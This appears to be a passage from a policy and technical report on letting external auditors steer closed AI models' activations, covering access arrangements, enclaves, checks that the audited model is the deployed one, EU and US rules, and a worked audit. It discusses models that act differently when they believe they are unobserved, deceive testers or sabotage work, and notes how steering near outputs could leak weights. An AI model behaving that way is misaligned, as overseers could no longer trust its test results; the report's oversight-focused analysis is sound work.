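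The ratings for write access cover both temporary changes to activations (steering) and lasting changes to weights, but they fit weight changes much better. Nearly all the examples involve altered weights: poisoning, backdoors, fine-tuning that removes safety training, and stolen weights with the safeguards removed. The paper defines manipulation as persistent and affecting everyone who uses the model afterwards. Steering ends with the run, so it is closer to the paper's definition of a jailbreak, which leaves the model unchanged and lasts only for the session.

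Hurel and colleagues rate the jailbreak risk as high for both write access and ordinary queries. Developers already accept a similar risk when they give evaluators versions of a model with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI apparently did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with such a version could do little more harm by steering the normal one.

A separate row for steering would therefore keep the high rating for jailbreaks and drop the one for manipulation. It would probably have a lower rating for access that outlasts the audit, because a forgotten steering account leaves no altered model behind. This assumes the server keeps the change temporary. Servers usually process several users' requests together, so a programming error could apply an auditor's steering to someone else's conversation. Developers can avoid this by running the audit on a separate copy of the model, which uses extra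 chips.

### Keeping the weights in place

De facto white-box access lets auditors run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. A developer can come close to providing this in several ways, which differ in what the auditor submits, where it runs and what comes back.

With any of them, the developer can limit how much data leaves its machines. A well-controlled steering test of ten features might produce 7.5 million tokens of text, or roughly 30 MB. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 GB. If the developer caps outgoing data at 100 MB a day, the auditor can export the results within a day, but exporting the weights would take about five and a half years. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth because it makes large-scale theft both difficult and easier to detect. A limit can't protect secrets that fit in a few words, such as the number of layers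 in the model.

### An endpoint with fixed directions

The most restricted arrangement is an endpoint that lets auditors steer the model using a preset list of feature directions. The auditor submits a prompt, a feature number and a steering strength, and gets back text, ideally with token probabilities.

Very little can leak this way. The auditor sees only text, not directions or activations, and ordinary customers can buy text in far larger quantities. The feature labels may reveal some of what the developer looks for in its own tests. Developers can reduce the risk further with the controls Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as endpoints limited to a defined task, accounts that expire automatically and reviews of the auditor's queries for suspicious patterns.

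However, the auditor has to trust the developer a great deal, because the menu may lack an important feature, a label may be wrong, or the server may not apply the steering correctly. A fixed menu is best for repeating an experiment the developer has already published. For example, Anthropic could let an auditor suppress the same evaluation-awareness directions it used on Claude Opus 4.6, but with test scenarios the auditor wrote. The auditor could then check whether cooperation with misuse rises as much as Anthropic reported, which outsiders can't do today.

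### An endpoint that accepts the auditor's directions

A more useful endpoint lets auditors submit directions they have built from contrasting prompts, which solves the problem of missing features. Building these directions requires a few megabytes of activations, which the developer can supply through the same endpoint with a daily limit.

Steering near the model's output would create a leak. The model's last step multiplies a vector x by a matrix W to produce a score for every possible next token. If the auditor adds αd to x just before this step, the scores change by

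W(x + αd) − Wx = αWd

A language model's final step multiplies a vector of activations, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. If x has 8,192 entries, an auditor who steered along each dimension in turn and saw every score could work out W one column at a time. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, W contains about a billion weights, or 1% of the weights in a 100-billion-weight model.

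Returning fewer scores makes the weights much harder to learn. If the server returned only the 20 highest, the auditor would need at least 50 million queries to learn a billion weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that several major providers restricted a feature of their public interfaces after researchers used it to reconstruct the full set of scores. A developer could also forbid steering at the last few layers. Most auditors would lose little, because published steering experiments mostly change the middle of the model. An auditor repeating Anthropic's experiment, which suppressed evaluation awareness at every layer, would need an exception.

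The auditor can also leak secrets to the developer. The developer can see what the auditor is looking for from the prompts and directions sent to the server, and could train the model to pass those tests. The auditor can partly hide the purpose of a test by mixing in unrelated directions, which a sound test needs as controls anyway.

### Running the auditor's code remotely

An endpoint can perform only the operations its designers thought of. To do more, the auditor can send a program for the server to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this for open-weight models, using software called NNsight.

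The researcher writes a few lines of Python that refer to parts of the model by name. In one example, the code sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model completes "The truth is the", which makes it invert its answer. NNsight first converts the code into an intervention graph, which lists each operation and where it connects to the model's own computation. The server then runs the graph and the model together and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

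Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. Sending the experiment to NDIF added roughly the same delay for every model size. For models with about 3 billion weights or more, NDIF was faster than the computing node they compared it with. NDIF also keeps its models in memory, so users don't have to wait for the weights to load.

The researchers also compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back to the server. Over a connection of about 60 MB per second, the two ran an unmodified model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Editing activations on the server is therefore better for speed as well as security.

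Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt their design, and say that companies could do so while keeping their models' parameters secret. A closed developer would have to change parts of the design. Before NDIF's users submit a request, they download a skeleton of the model without its parameters. The skeleton reveals the model's layers and their sizes, which many developers keep secret. NDIF's users can also work with a copy of the parameters. This is harmless when anyone can download the model, but a closed developer would have to stop auditors from saving the parameters or any values from which they could calculate them.

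The intervention graph makes this easier to enforce, because the server can inspect every operation before running it. For instance, it could reject any graph that saves parameters and return only text, token probabilities, averages and a limited number of activations. Ordinary code is much harder to check. Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own researchers, lets users attach arbitrary code to a model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this means users can't safely share a copy of the model, so each needs a separate one.

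### Working on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's premises, where the developer keeps full control over access to the weights. In 2025 they considered this not yet feasible, because no international authority for AI inspections existed and governments might resist visits by foreign inspectors. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime. Companies have since hosted outsiders. For example, METR staff spent several days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

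For a steering audit, the auditor would bring prompts and code to a machine that has the model but no internet connection. The auditor could examine anything on that machine, change plans after each result and train a new feature dictionary without moving terabytes of activations. The auditor would take away only a report and selected results, after the developer had checked them for secrets. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including escorts, background checks and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices.

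An auditor can remember how the developer trains its models, even though nobody can memorise the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could inadvertently pass on such knowledge. The precautions also take up staff time that the developer may not be able to spare.

Even an auditor working in the developer's building has to trust the developer about which model is being tested. The developer set up the machine, which may contain an earlier checkpoint or a version with extra safety training. The auditor can't tell from looking at a 200 GB file whether it is the model that customers use.

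### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can sign a statement of exactly which software the enclave loaded, and outsiders can check the signature. This is called remote attestation, and it relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash.

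Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses an enclave for safety tests. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key and signs a statement about its software.
3. The auditor and the developer check the statement. The auditor then uploads the test and the developer uploads the model, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
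4. The enclave runs the test and calculates one overall result.
5. The enclave signs a certificate that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes it in a public log.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions and so can't train the model to answer them. Schnabl and colleagues tested this setup with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs). They compared the results with those from the same number of CPU cores without an enclave, and with those from an uncompressed copy of the model on a graphics chip (GPU).

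| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the bare CPU and, going by the prices in the paper's table, about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the bare CPU and the GPU. A steering test that produces 7.5 million tokens would cost about $435 in this enclave, compared with $9 on the GPU. That is affordable, but at the measured speeds the test would take 47 days in the enclave and about ten hours on the GPU.

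Enclaves on GPUs are far more practical. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without enclave protection. The protection reduced tokens per second by 15.4% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 2.9% when it handled 64 at once. Tlaie and Farrell had left open whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, and these results partly answer that. But a frontier model has to be spread over many chips, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the H100's protection didn't support this.

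None of these trials involved steering, but it would be easy to add in principle, because the test could include the steering code and directions, and the certificate would then cover them. The larger limitation is that Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases only one overall result. That is enough for a test the auditor has fully specified, such as whether suppressing a certain direction raises the rate of deception on a new set of prompts, but not for exploring a model, when the auditor has to read the answers to decide what to try next. An auditor could explore through an endpoint first, then use the enclave to confirm the main findings.

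With an enclave, the auditor trusts the hardware maker instead of the developer, but researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which certificate to believe. This increases the developer's risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights. A certificate also proves only that a particular test ran on a particular model, not that the test was well designed.

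### Is it the model that customers use?

A developer might submit one model for audit and deploy another. It may not intend to deceive anyone, since companies often compress models to save money or update them soon after release. The auditor still needs to know whether the results apply to the deployed model.

Comparing the two models' text is a weak test. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed version, and the classifiers did no better than guessing, although the same approach had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart in an earlier study. A statistical comparison could detect some compressed models, but it did no better than chance when the provider used the compressed version for only 20% of requests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that methods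 based only on output are often not very robust against realistic substitutions.

These tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Most compare a service with the claimed model in one reference configuration. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a provider can therefore appear to have swapped the model when it has only changed the deployment, for instance by using a new system prompt.

Token probabilities are a stronger clue, but Cai and colleagues note that the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison. A steerable endpoint could provide that comparison. With the steering strength set to zero, it should give nearly the same probabilities as the public product for the same prompt and settings. Small differences are normal because hardware and software slightly affect the calculation. The auditor should use ordinary-looking prompts, sent from accounts the developer can't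 connect with the audit, since a developer that recognised the test could send those requests to the audited model. The public product also has to return probabilities, which OpenAI's interface did in March 2025 but Anthropic's didn't.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares activations. The provider and a trusted verifier run the same text through the model, and each multiplies the resulting activation vector a by the same random matrix P:

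f = Pa

P has far fewer rows than a has entries, so f is a short fingerprint of the activations. If the provider ran the right model, the two fingerprints should nearly match. The verifier needs the weights, so for a closed model it would have to be either someone the developer trusts with them, such as a government institute, or a program running in an enclave.

The most direct way for a developer to show that customers are getting the audited model would be to serve them from enclaves too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each reply comes with a certificate showing that it came from the model with the audited hash. If the developer compresses the model, an enclave can certify that the new file came from the old one, but compression may still change how the model responds to steering. Moving a whole product into enclaves would take a lot of work. In the meantime, an auditor on site could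 hash the weights on a few randomly chosen production servers and compare the results with the hash on the audit machine.

### Did the server apply the steering?

If the server ignores a steering request, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect. Steering a feature with a well-known effect can help catch accidental failures, but a dishonest operator could set up the server to steer that feature properly and ignore requests to steer features related to deception.

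Fingerprints like DiFR's could provide a stricter test. Suppose the server steers at one layer and returns a fingerprint of the activations there, before and after the change, for the same token of the prompt. The difference between them should be

P(h + αd) − Ph = αPd

The auditor knows P, α and d, so they can predict the difference without seeing the activations. For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8), α = 10 and P has the single row (0.5, 0.5), the fingerprint should rise by 10 × 0.7 = 7, whatever h was. A different result would mean the server had added the wrong vector. However, a dishonest developer could run the model normally and add 7 to the fingerprint afterwards.

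To rule that out, the auditor has to check that the model's later layers used the changed activations. In the simplest test described in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server gives the client access to a record of every activation in a run. The client picks a neuron at random, reads the activations that feed into it and recalculates its value from the true weights. If 1% of the values were wrong, 300 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. In a steered run, the recorded values should match the recalculated ones everywhere except at the steered layer, where they should differ by exactly αd.

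The paper presents this test only as a starting point. The test would almost always miss a single altered neuron among millions, and it requires the developer to reveal some of the true weights. If each neuron has 8,192 weights, 300 checks would reveal about 2.5 million, or 0.0025% of a model with 100 billion. The developer would have to publish a hash-based commitment to all the weights beforehand, so that it couldn't make up the ones it revealed.

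Attestation can cover steering more simply if the model runs in an enclave. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the enclave sign a record containing the hashes of the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings and any rules for changing activations or filtering output. A protected log would record every change to those rules. The record and log would also show whether the developer steers the product it sells. If it does, an audit of the unsteered model could be misleading.

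Auditors who can't get an enclave could run most experiments through an endpoint and then repeat a random sample on site, on a machine whose weights they have checked. If 5% of the runs were falsified, repeating 60 randomly chosen runs would expose at least one falsified run about 95% of the time. The developer mustn't know in advance which runs the auditor will repeat.

### The arrangements compared

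| Arrangement | Tests it permits | Leak risk for the developer | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint with fixed directions | Repeating the developer's steering experiments on new prompts | Low: text and feature labels | The dictionary, the labels, the model's identity and the server |
| Endpoint that accepts the auditor's directions | Steering towards concepts the auditor chooses, with proper controls | Low to moderate: some activations, and weights if the output layers are open | The model's identity and the server |
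| Remote execution of the auditor's code | Nearly any experiment, including patching and gradients, within limits on what leaves | Moderate: depends on how well the server screens code and results | The model's identity and the server |
| On-site work on an isolated machine | Everything above, plus open-ended exploration and training a dictionary | Low for weights, higher for knowledge of methods | The model's identity, unless the auditor can check hashes on production servers |
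| Secure enclave with attestation | Tests specified in advance, with a result others can verify | Low, unless someone breaks the enclave | The hardware maker, and a link between the audited hash and the deployed model |

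## Rules and terms for auditors' access

An outside auditor who wants to steer a closed model normally needs the developer's consent. The main exception is in the European Union, where the European Commission can demand deep access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Private auditors there still depend on a voluntary code and on their contracts with developers. Those contracts also affect how credible a finding about a model's features is, because they determine who picks the features, who pays and what the auditor can publish.

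### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92*, from its online edition of the EU's AI Act, sets out two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act if the information the office has gathered isn't enough. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and can request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, this power took effect on 2 August 2026.

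The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the details of access under Article 92, which doesn't mention weights or activations. The regulation allows the Commission to request model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". A request can cover every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

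The regulation doesn't mention activations either, and it doesn't define "system state". Activations change as a model processes a conversation, so permission to inspect and modify the state seems to cover both reading and steering. A developer could argue that "system state" means something else, such as the conversation history or the contents of the model's memory. That argument matters less because the clause on employees lets the Commission ask to steer any model that the developer's staff can steer. EU law therefore probably lets the Commission demand steering if steering suits the purpose of the evaluation.

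The Commission can also require a developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This stops the developer from learning the tests, but it removes a record that could expose a careless or dishonest evaluator.

It's less clear that the Commission has the people to use these powers well. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Outside experts could help, but the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but METR and Apollo Research gained much of their experience with closed models through agreements with developers.

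Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power. An auditor hired by a developer, a customer or an insurer can't.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer who follows it complies with the AI Act, which is a strong incentive to sign.

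The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers evaluators' access in two appendices. Appendix 3.4 requires that model evaluation teams get adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. The teams must also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 requires developers to also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4".

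Sources disagree about which evaluators the list in Appendix 3.4 applies to. Apollo Research presents it as a standard for in-house evaluators, while Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) treats it as something developers must provide to external ones. The text supports the second reading, since Appendix 3.5 refers back to the list and Appendix 3.4 mentions external evaluators when it discusses staffing.

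Under the Code, external evaluators are entitled to the same standard of access as in-house teams, but the standard is vague. A developer could cite the words "as appropriate" to argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need activations. The Code also doesn't specify whether access to activations means reading them or changing them, so an evaluator could receive every kind of access it lists and still be unable to steer features.

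Appendix 3.2 offers a better argument for steering. It requires evaluations, including external ones, to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. If suppressing evaluation awareness is state of the art, an evaluator who can't do it may be unable to meet the standard.

Whether access to steering counts as "the state of the art" under the Code is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues match that term to their middle access level, and match their highest level, the first to include steering, to "more innovative" methods. Apollo wants official guidelines to treat deeper access as state of the art for tests of whether people could lose control of a model. Anthropic had published steering results for several models before Apollo proposed this in May 2026. That supports Apollo's case, but one company's practice doesn't establish an industry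 standard. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time.

The duty to use external evaluators also has exceptions. A developer can do without them if the new model is at least as safe as an existing reference model, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a sufficient search. A developer that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

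Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate length for most evaluations. The week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be enough to repeat a steering experiment with ready-made directions, but probably not to build new ones, test them properly and investigate unexpected results.

The rules for testing after release give evaluators less access to internals but protect publication more strongly. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and a version with fewer safeguards. The list doesn't include activations. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

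Developers must also report to the AI Office what access they gave internal and external evaluators. The Office can compare the two, so it could notice if a company had steered a model in-house without letting external evaluators do the same.

### US laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how involved third-party evaluators were in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. The law treats model weights as something developers must protect from theft, but it has no provisions on activations or steering and gives outside auditors no right of access to a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

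Two other Californian bills concern auditors. In early versions from 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. A register might help a customer find a qualified auditor, but it wouldn't give that auditor permission to steer. Under Illinois' SB 315 or any similar bill, even a duty to hire an auditor doesn't settle whether the auditor can read or change activations.

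The White House accord is voluntary. OpenAI promised an independent assessment under it, but a company could arrange that kind of assessment using only documents and black-box tests.

Apollo Research argues that without deeper access, evaluations could fail to serve the aims of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It also suggests that officials could write access requirements into the evaluation frameworks for AI that the US government buys for high-stakes uses, drawing on provisions in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. This might be quicker than passing a new law, but it would apply only to developers who want to sell to the government.

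### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They shouldn't be confused with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Typical length | Access to the model | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Black-box, with several versions, chains of thought and filters that can be switched off | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
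| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, including logits | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all the company's models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 auditors largely take the developer's statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. AAL-3 auditors can investigate anything in the company, and AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain and that the dates for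 the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon.

Auditors therefore first get full access to internals at AAL-3, which also involves a multi-year investigation of the whole company. This combination makes sense for Brundage and colleagues, who worry that an audit can be right about one model but misleading about the company, which may be running a riskier version internally. However, an auditor who only wants to steer one model for a month needs a permission from AAL-3 but not most of what comes with it.

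Brundage and colleagues allow access to vary with the audit, so an AAL-2 audit could include a steerable endpoint. The audit report should then list the auditor's permissions as well as the AAL. More access doesn't guarantee a better conclusion. UK AISI's blue team had the models' weights and still misjudged most of the models.

### Access parity

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, published a more specific proposal. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) has three main recommendations:

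- Minimum access: evaluators get raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations.
- Steerable endpoints: if a developer uses steering to make a model less aware of tests, its external evaluators can do the equivalent.
- Access parity: external evaluators get functionally equivalent access to whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on.

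As an exception to the parity rule, the developer can refuse access if it shows that the access is unnecessary, or that an alternative would let evaluators test for loss of control equally well. For example, an evaluator measuring a model's knowledge of chemistry might not need to steer it. Functional equivalence also means that an evaluator doesn't need the weights if a remote endpoint allows the same experiments.

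Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense, because an evaluator can hardly show in advance what an experiment would find. But the proposal doesn't specify who would judge the developer's case. A developer could argue that outside steering is unnecessary because its own steering found nothing, which would defeat the purpose of an independent check. Independent mediation of access disputes, which Brundage and colleagues suggest, would help.

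Under parity, a company that never steers its models during safety tests doesn't have to provide a steerable endpoint, so it could avoid the obligation by testing less thoroughly. The minimum standard partly addresses this by including activations regardless. A stronger rule would also let evaluators steer whenever a developer's safety claim depends on what a model would do if it didn't recognise a test.

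Apollo bases its proposal on the assumption that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, which is stronger than the evidence supports. In Anthropic's steering experiments, suppressing awareness increased cooperation with misuse but left several kinds of serious misconduct near zero. But a weaker premise is enough, because evaluators who can't tell whether awareness affected a result need some way to find out.

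Evaluators also stand to gain from wider access. Apollo specialises in testing for deception, and deeper access would give it more work and make its conclusions more valuable. Brundage's co-authors include people from Apollo, METR and Transluce, as well as businesses that sell assurance services. Their interest is a reason to want more trials that compare auditors with and without internal access, especially since existing results are mixed. It doesn't make the arguments wrong, just as Google's support for the RUSI project didn't make its risk ratings wrong.

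### Cost, security and staff time

Developers object to deeper access partly because of its cost. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million, and that estimate may not include all the time the developer's own staff spend on it. The largest companies can afford this. Anthropic's planned investment in embedded evaluation and related work averages at least $200 million a year, enough for about 200 audits at that price. A shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger constraint than money.

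The security objection to letting auditors steer features is weaker than the objection to giving them the weights, but auditors can still learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding non-disclosure agreements to the technical safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which the people who see confidential material take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

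Staff time is harder to deal with. Someone has to set up the access, supervise it and answer the evaluators' questions, often just before a release, when the people who know the model best are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms, so that they negotiate less. That would help, but the developer would still have to provide an endpoint that lets evaluators steer the model. A developer that already steers its models has much of the software, though it would have to make that software safe for outsiders to use. It could then reuse the endpoint for later audits.

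Industry lobbyists raised a related objection, that a draft of the EU code demanded far more time, computing and access than existing norms. This was true, but those norms mostly reflected what developers had chosen to offer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the costs because companies already volunteer for external assessments. This argument is weak because those assessments mostly use black-box access, so they show only that companies consider black-box testing worthwhile.

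### Who chooses the features and who pays

An audit can be unreliable even when the auditor has full permission to steer. If the developer chooses the features, the auditor might only be confirming the developer's own results. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should choose their methods, define success and failure, and change the scope when they find something unexpected. The contract for a steering audit should therefore let auditors search the whole feature dictionary and use their own steering directions.

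Auditors need limits too, so Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measurements and criteria before they know the results. An auditor could explore freely at first, then register the most interesting features and test them on new prompts. The auditor should report which findings came from each stage.

Payment shouldn't depend on the result, but even then an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. At $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, an auditor would need annual revenue of at least $6.7 million to stay within the 15% limit, and $10 million to stay within the 10% limit. Many specialist evaluators would struggle to earn that much, and Brundage and colleagues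 accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

They also want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and firms to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Under that rule, Accenture's business of helping clients deploy AI and Goodfire's hopes of selling its tools to developers would both need careful handling. Paying auditors from a common pool would make their income depend less on whether the developer is satisfied. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026.

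### Publication and refusals

Developers have legitimate reasons to check a report before publication, since it might reveal a trade secret or a working attack on the model's safeguards, or contain a mistake. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and respond to the draft on the record, but the auditor would decide the conclusions. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a redacted version or a summary.

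The EU code's 30-day limit on delaying publication applies to testing after release. For evaluations before release, the code says developers must send the AI Office any available external reports, as far as confidentiality permits, and let evaluators keep control over publication. It doesn't give evaluators a right to publish everything they learn, so auditors need a contract that defines confidential information narrowly and sets a deadline for the company's review.

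The contract should also allow the auditor to disclose what the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues want reports to list any exclusions and the reasons for them, including denial of access. If a company refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against the company's claim, as financial auditors do.

How much it should count depends on why companies refuse. Suppose that 10% of models have a problem that steering would reveal, that companies with such a problem refuse access 60% of the time, and that other companies refuse 20% of the time. After a refusal, the chance of a problem is

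(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

If both kinds of company refused equally often, for example because neither had a secure endpoint, the chance would stay at 10%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the report needs to include the company's reason for refusing, and why a refusal is far from proof of a problem.

### Calibration and repetition

To estimate the auditor's detection rate, the contract could require a blind trial on copies of the model with planted behaviours and harmless decoys. Someone independent of both the auditor and the developer should specify the behaviours, because the developer could choose ones that are easy to find.

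A small trial gives only a rough estimate of an auditor's detection rate. If the auditor catches 8 of 10 planted behaviours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The report should include that range and the number of decoys the auditor wrongly flagged.

Finally, a second auditor should be able to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues want the first auditor to document its procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another to reproduce the key steps with the same access. That access is difficult to maintain with closed models because developers update and retire them, and a steering direction made for one version may not work on the next. Charnock and colleagues therefore value stable access to the same model even after newer versions appear. For a steering audit, the developer would have to keep the audited checkpoint, the feature dictionary and the software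 that applied the steering, perhaps for a year.

The second auditor should build a new direction from different prompts rather than only rerun the same code, which would reproduce any error in it. If the two directions gave different results, the original finding might depend on the first auditor's choice of prompts.

### Auditing one claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its new model does not behave worse when it believes it is unobserved. Steering is most useful for testing claims like this, because a tester can't easily convince a capable model that nobody is watching. The example below uses invented results.

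The auditor must first make the claim precise. A model can think that a conversation is real and still expect someone to review it, so being unobserved is different from not being in a test. Anthropic treated the two separately when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. The auditor and the developer agree on one version of the model, 200 scenarios and a list of misbehaviours, including helping with misuse, deceiving users and sabotaging work. They also agree that the claim fails if the overall misbehaviour rate rises by one percentage point or more.

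If the model normally misbehaves in 2% of answers, a margin of one percentage point would allow misbehavior to increase by nearly half. That might be tolerable for mild flattery but not for sabotage, so the auditor sets a separate, much stricter limit for severe misconduct.

The auditor and the developer then negotiate a contract. The auditor needs to sample the model, see its raw reasoning, read activations, and steer with its own directions. The developer agrees to all of this except steering in the last few layers, where outputs could reveal some of the weights. It gives that reason in writing, and the auditor can publish it. A fund shared by several developers pays the auditor a fixed fee. The developer has 30 business days to request redactions, but it can't change the conclusions.

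The auditor builds one direction from pairs of prompts that differ in whether anyone will review the model's work. It also searches the developer's dictionary for features related to monitoring. It tries several steering strengths on half of the scenarios, then registers one direction and one strength before using the other half.

Before the main test, the auditor examines 20 altered copies of the model. Ten misbehave when they classify the situation as unobserved, and ten have unrelated quirks. The auditor flags eight of the first group and one of the second. Steering the eight copies towards "unobserved" makes them misbehave more, which shows that the steering works.

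The auditor then runs the real model on the remaining 100 scenarios, with 50 answers to each in every condition.

| Condition | Misbehaviour in 5,000 answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 100 | 2.0% |
| Prompt says that nobody will review the work | 105 | 2.1% |
| Steering towards "unobserved" | 110 | 2.2% |
| Steering of equal size with unrelated features | 104 | 2.1% |

Steering raised the rate by 0.2 points compared with the ordinary run. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the true change probably lies between −0.4 and 0.8, within the agreed limit of one point. However, the 50 answers to the same scenario aren't fully independent, so the auditor has to recalculate the margin by scenario. If the new range extends past the limit, which it could, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more scenarios.

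None of the 5,000 answers under "unobserved" steering involved sabotage. Again assuming independence, the auditor can be 95% confident that the sabotage rate in these scenarios is below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Even that may not be low enough, because a long-running agent might take thousands of actions a day.

If steering had raised the rate to 5%, the auditor would still have to check whether it had weakened the model's general suspicion of harmful requests, the problem that complicated Anthropic's results. The auditor would also look for an ordinary prompt that produced the same change, because such a prompt would be stronger evidence against the claim.

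The blind trial helps in judging how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has this problem. If one model in ten has it, and audits have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a clean audit reduces the chance from 10% to about 2.4%. If the true detection rate is only 44%, the chance after a clean audit is still about 6.4%.

A second auditor builds its own direction, writes 50 new scenarios and gets a similar result. Since it uses the same model and endpoint, it could miss some of the same problems as the first auditor, such as a fault in the server.

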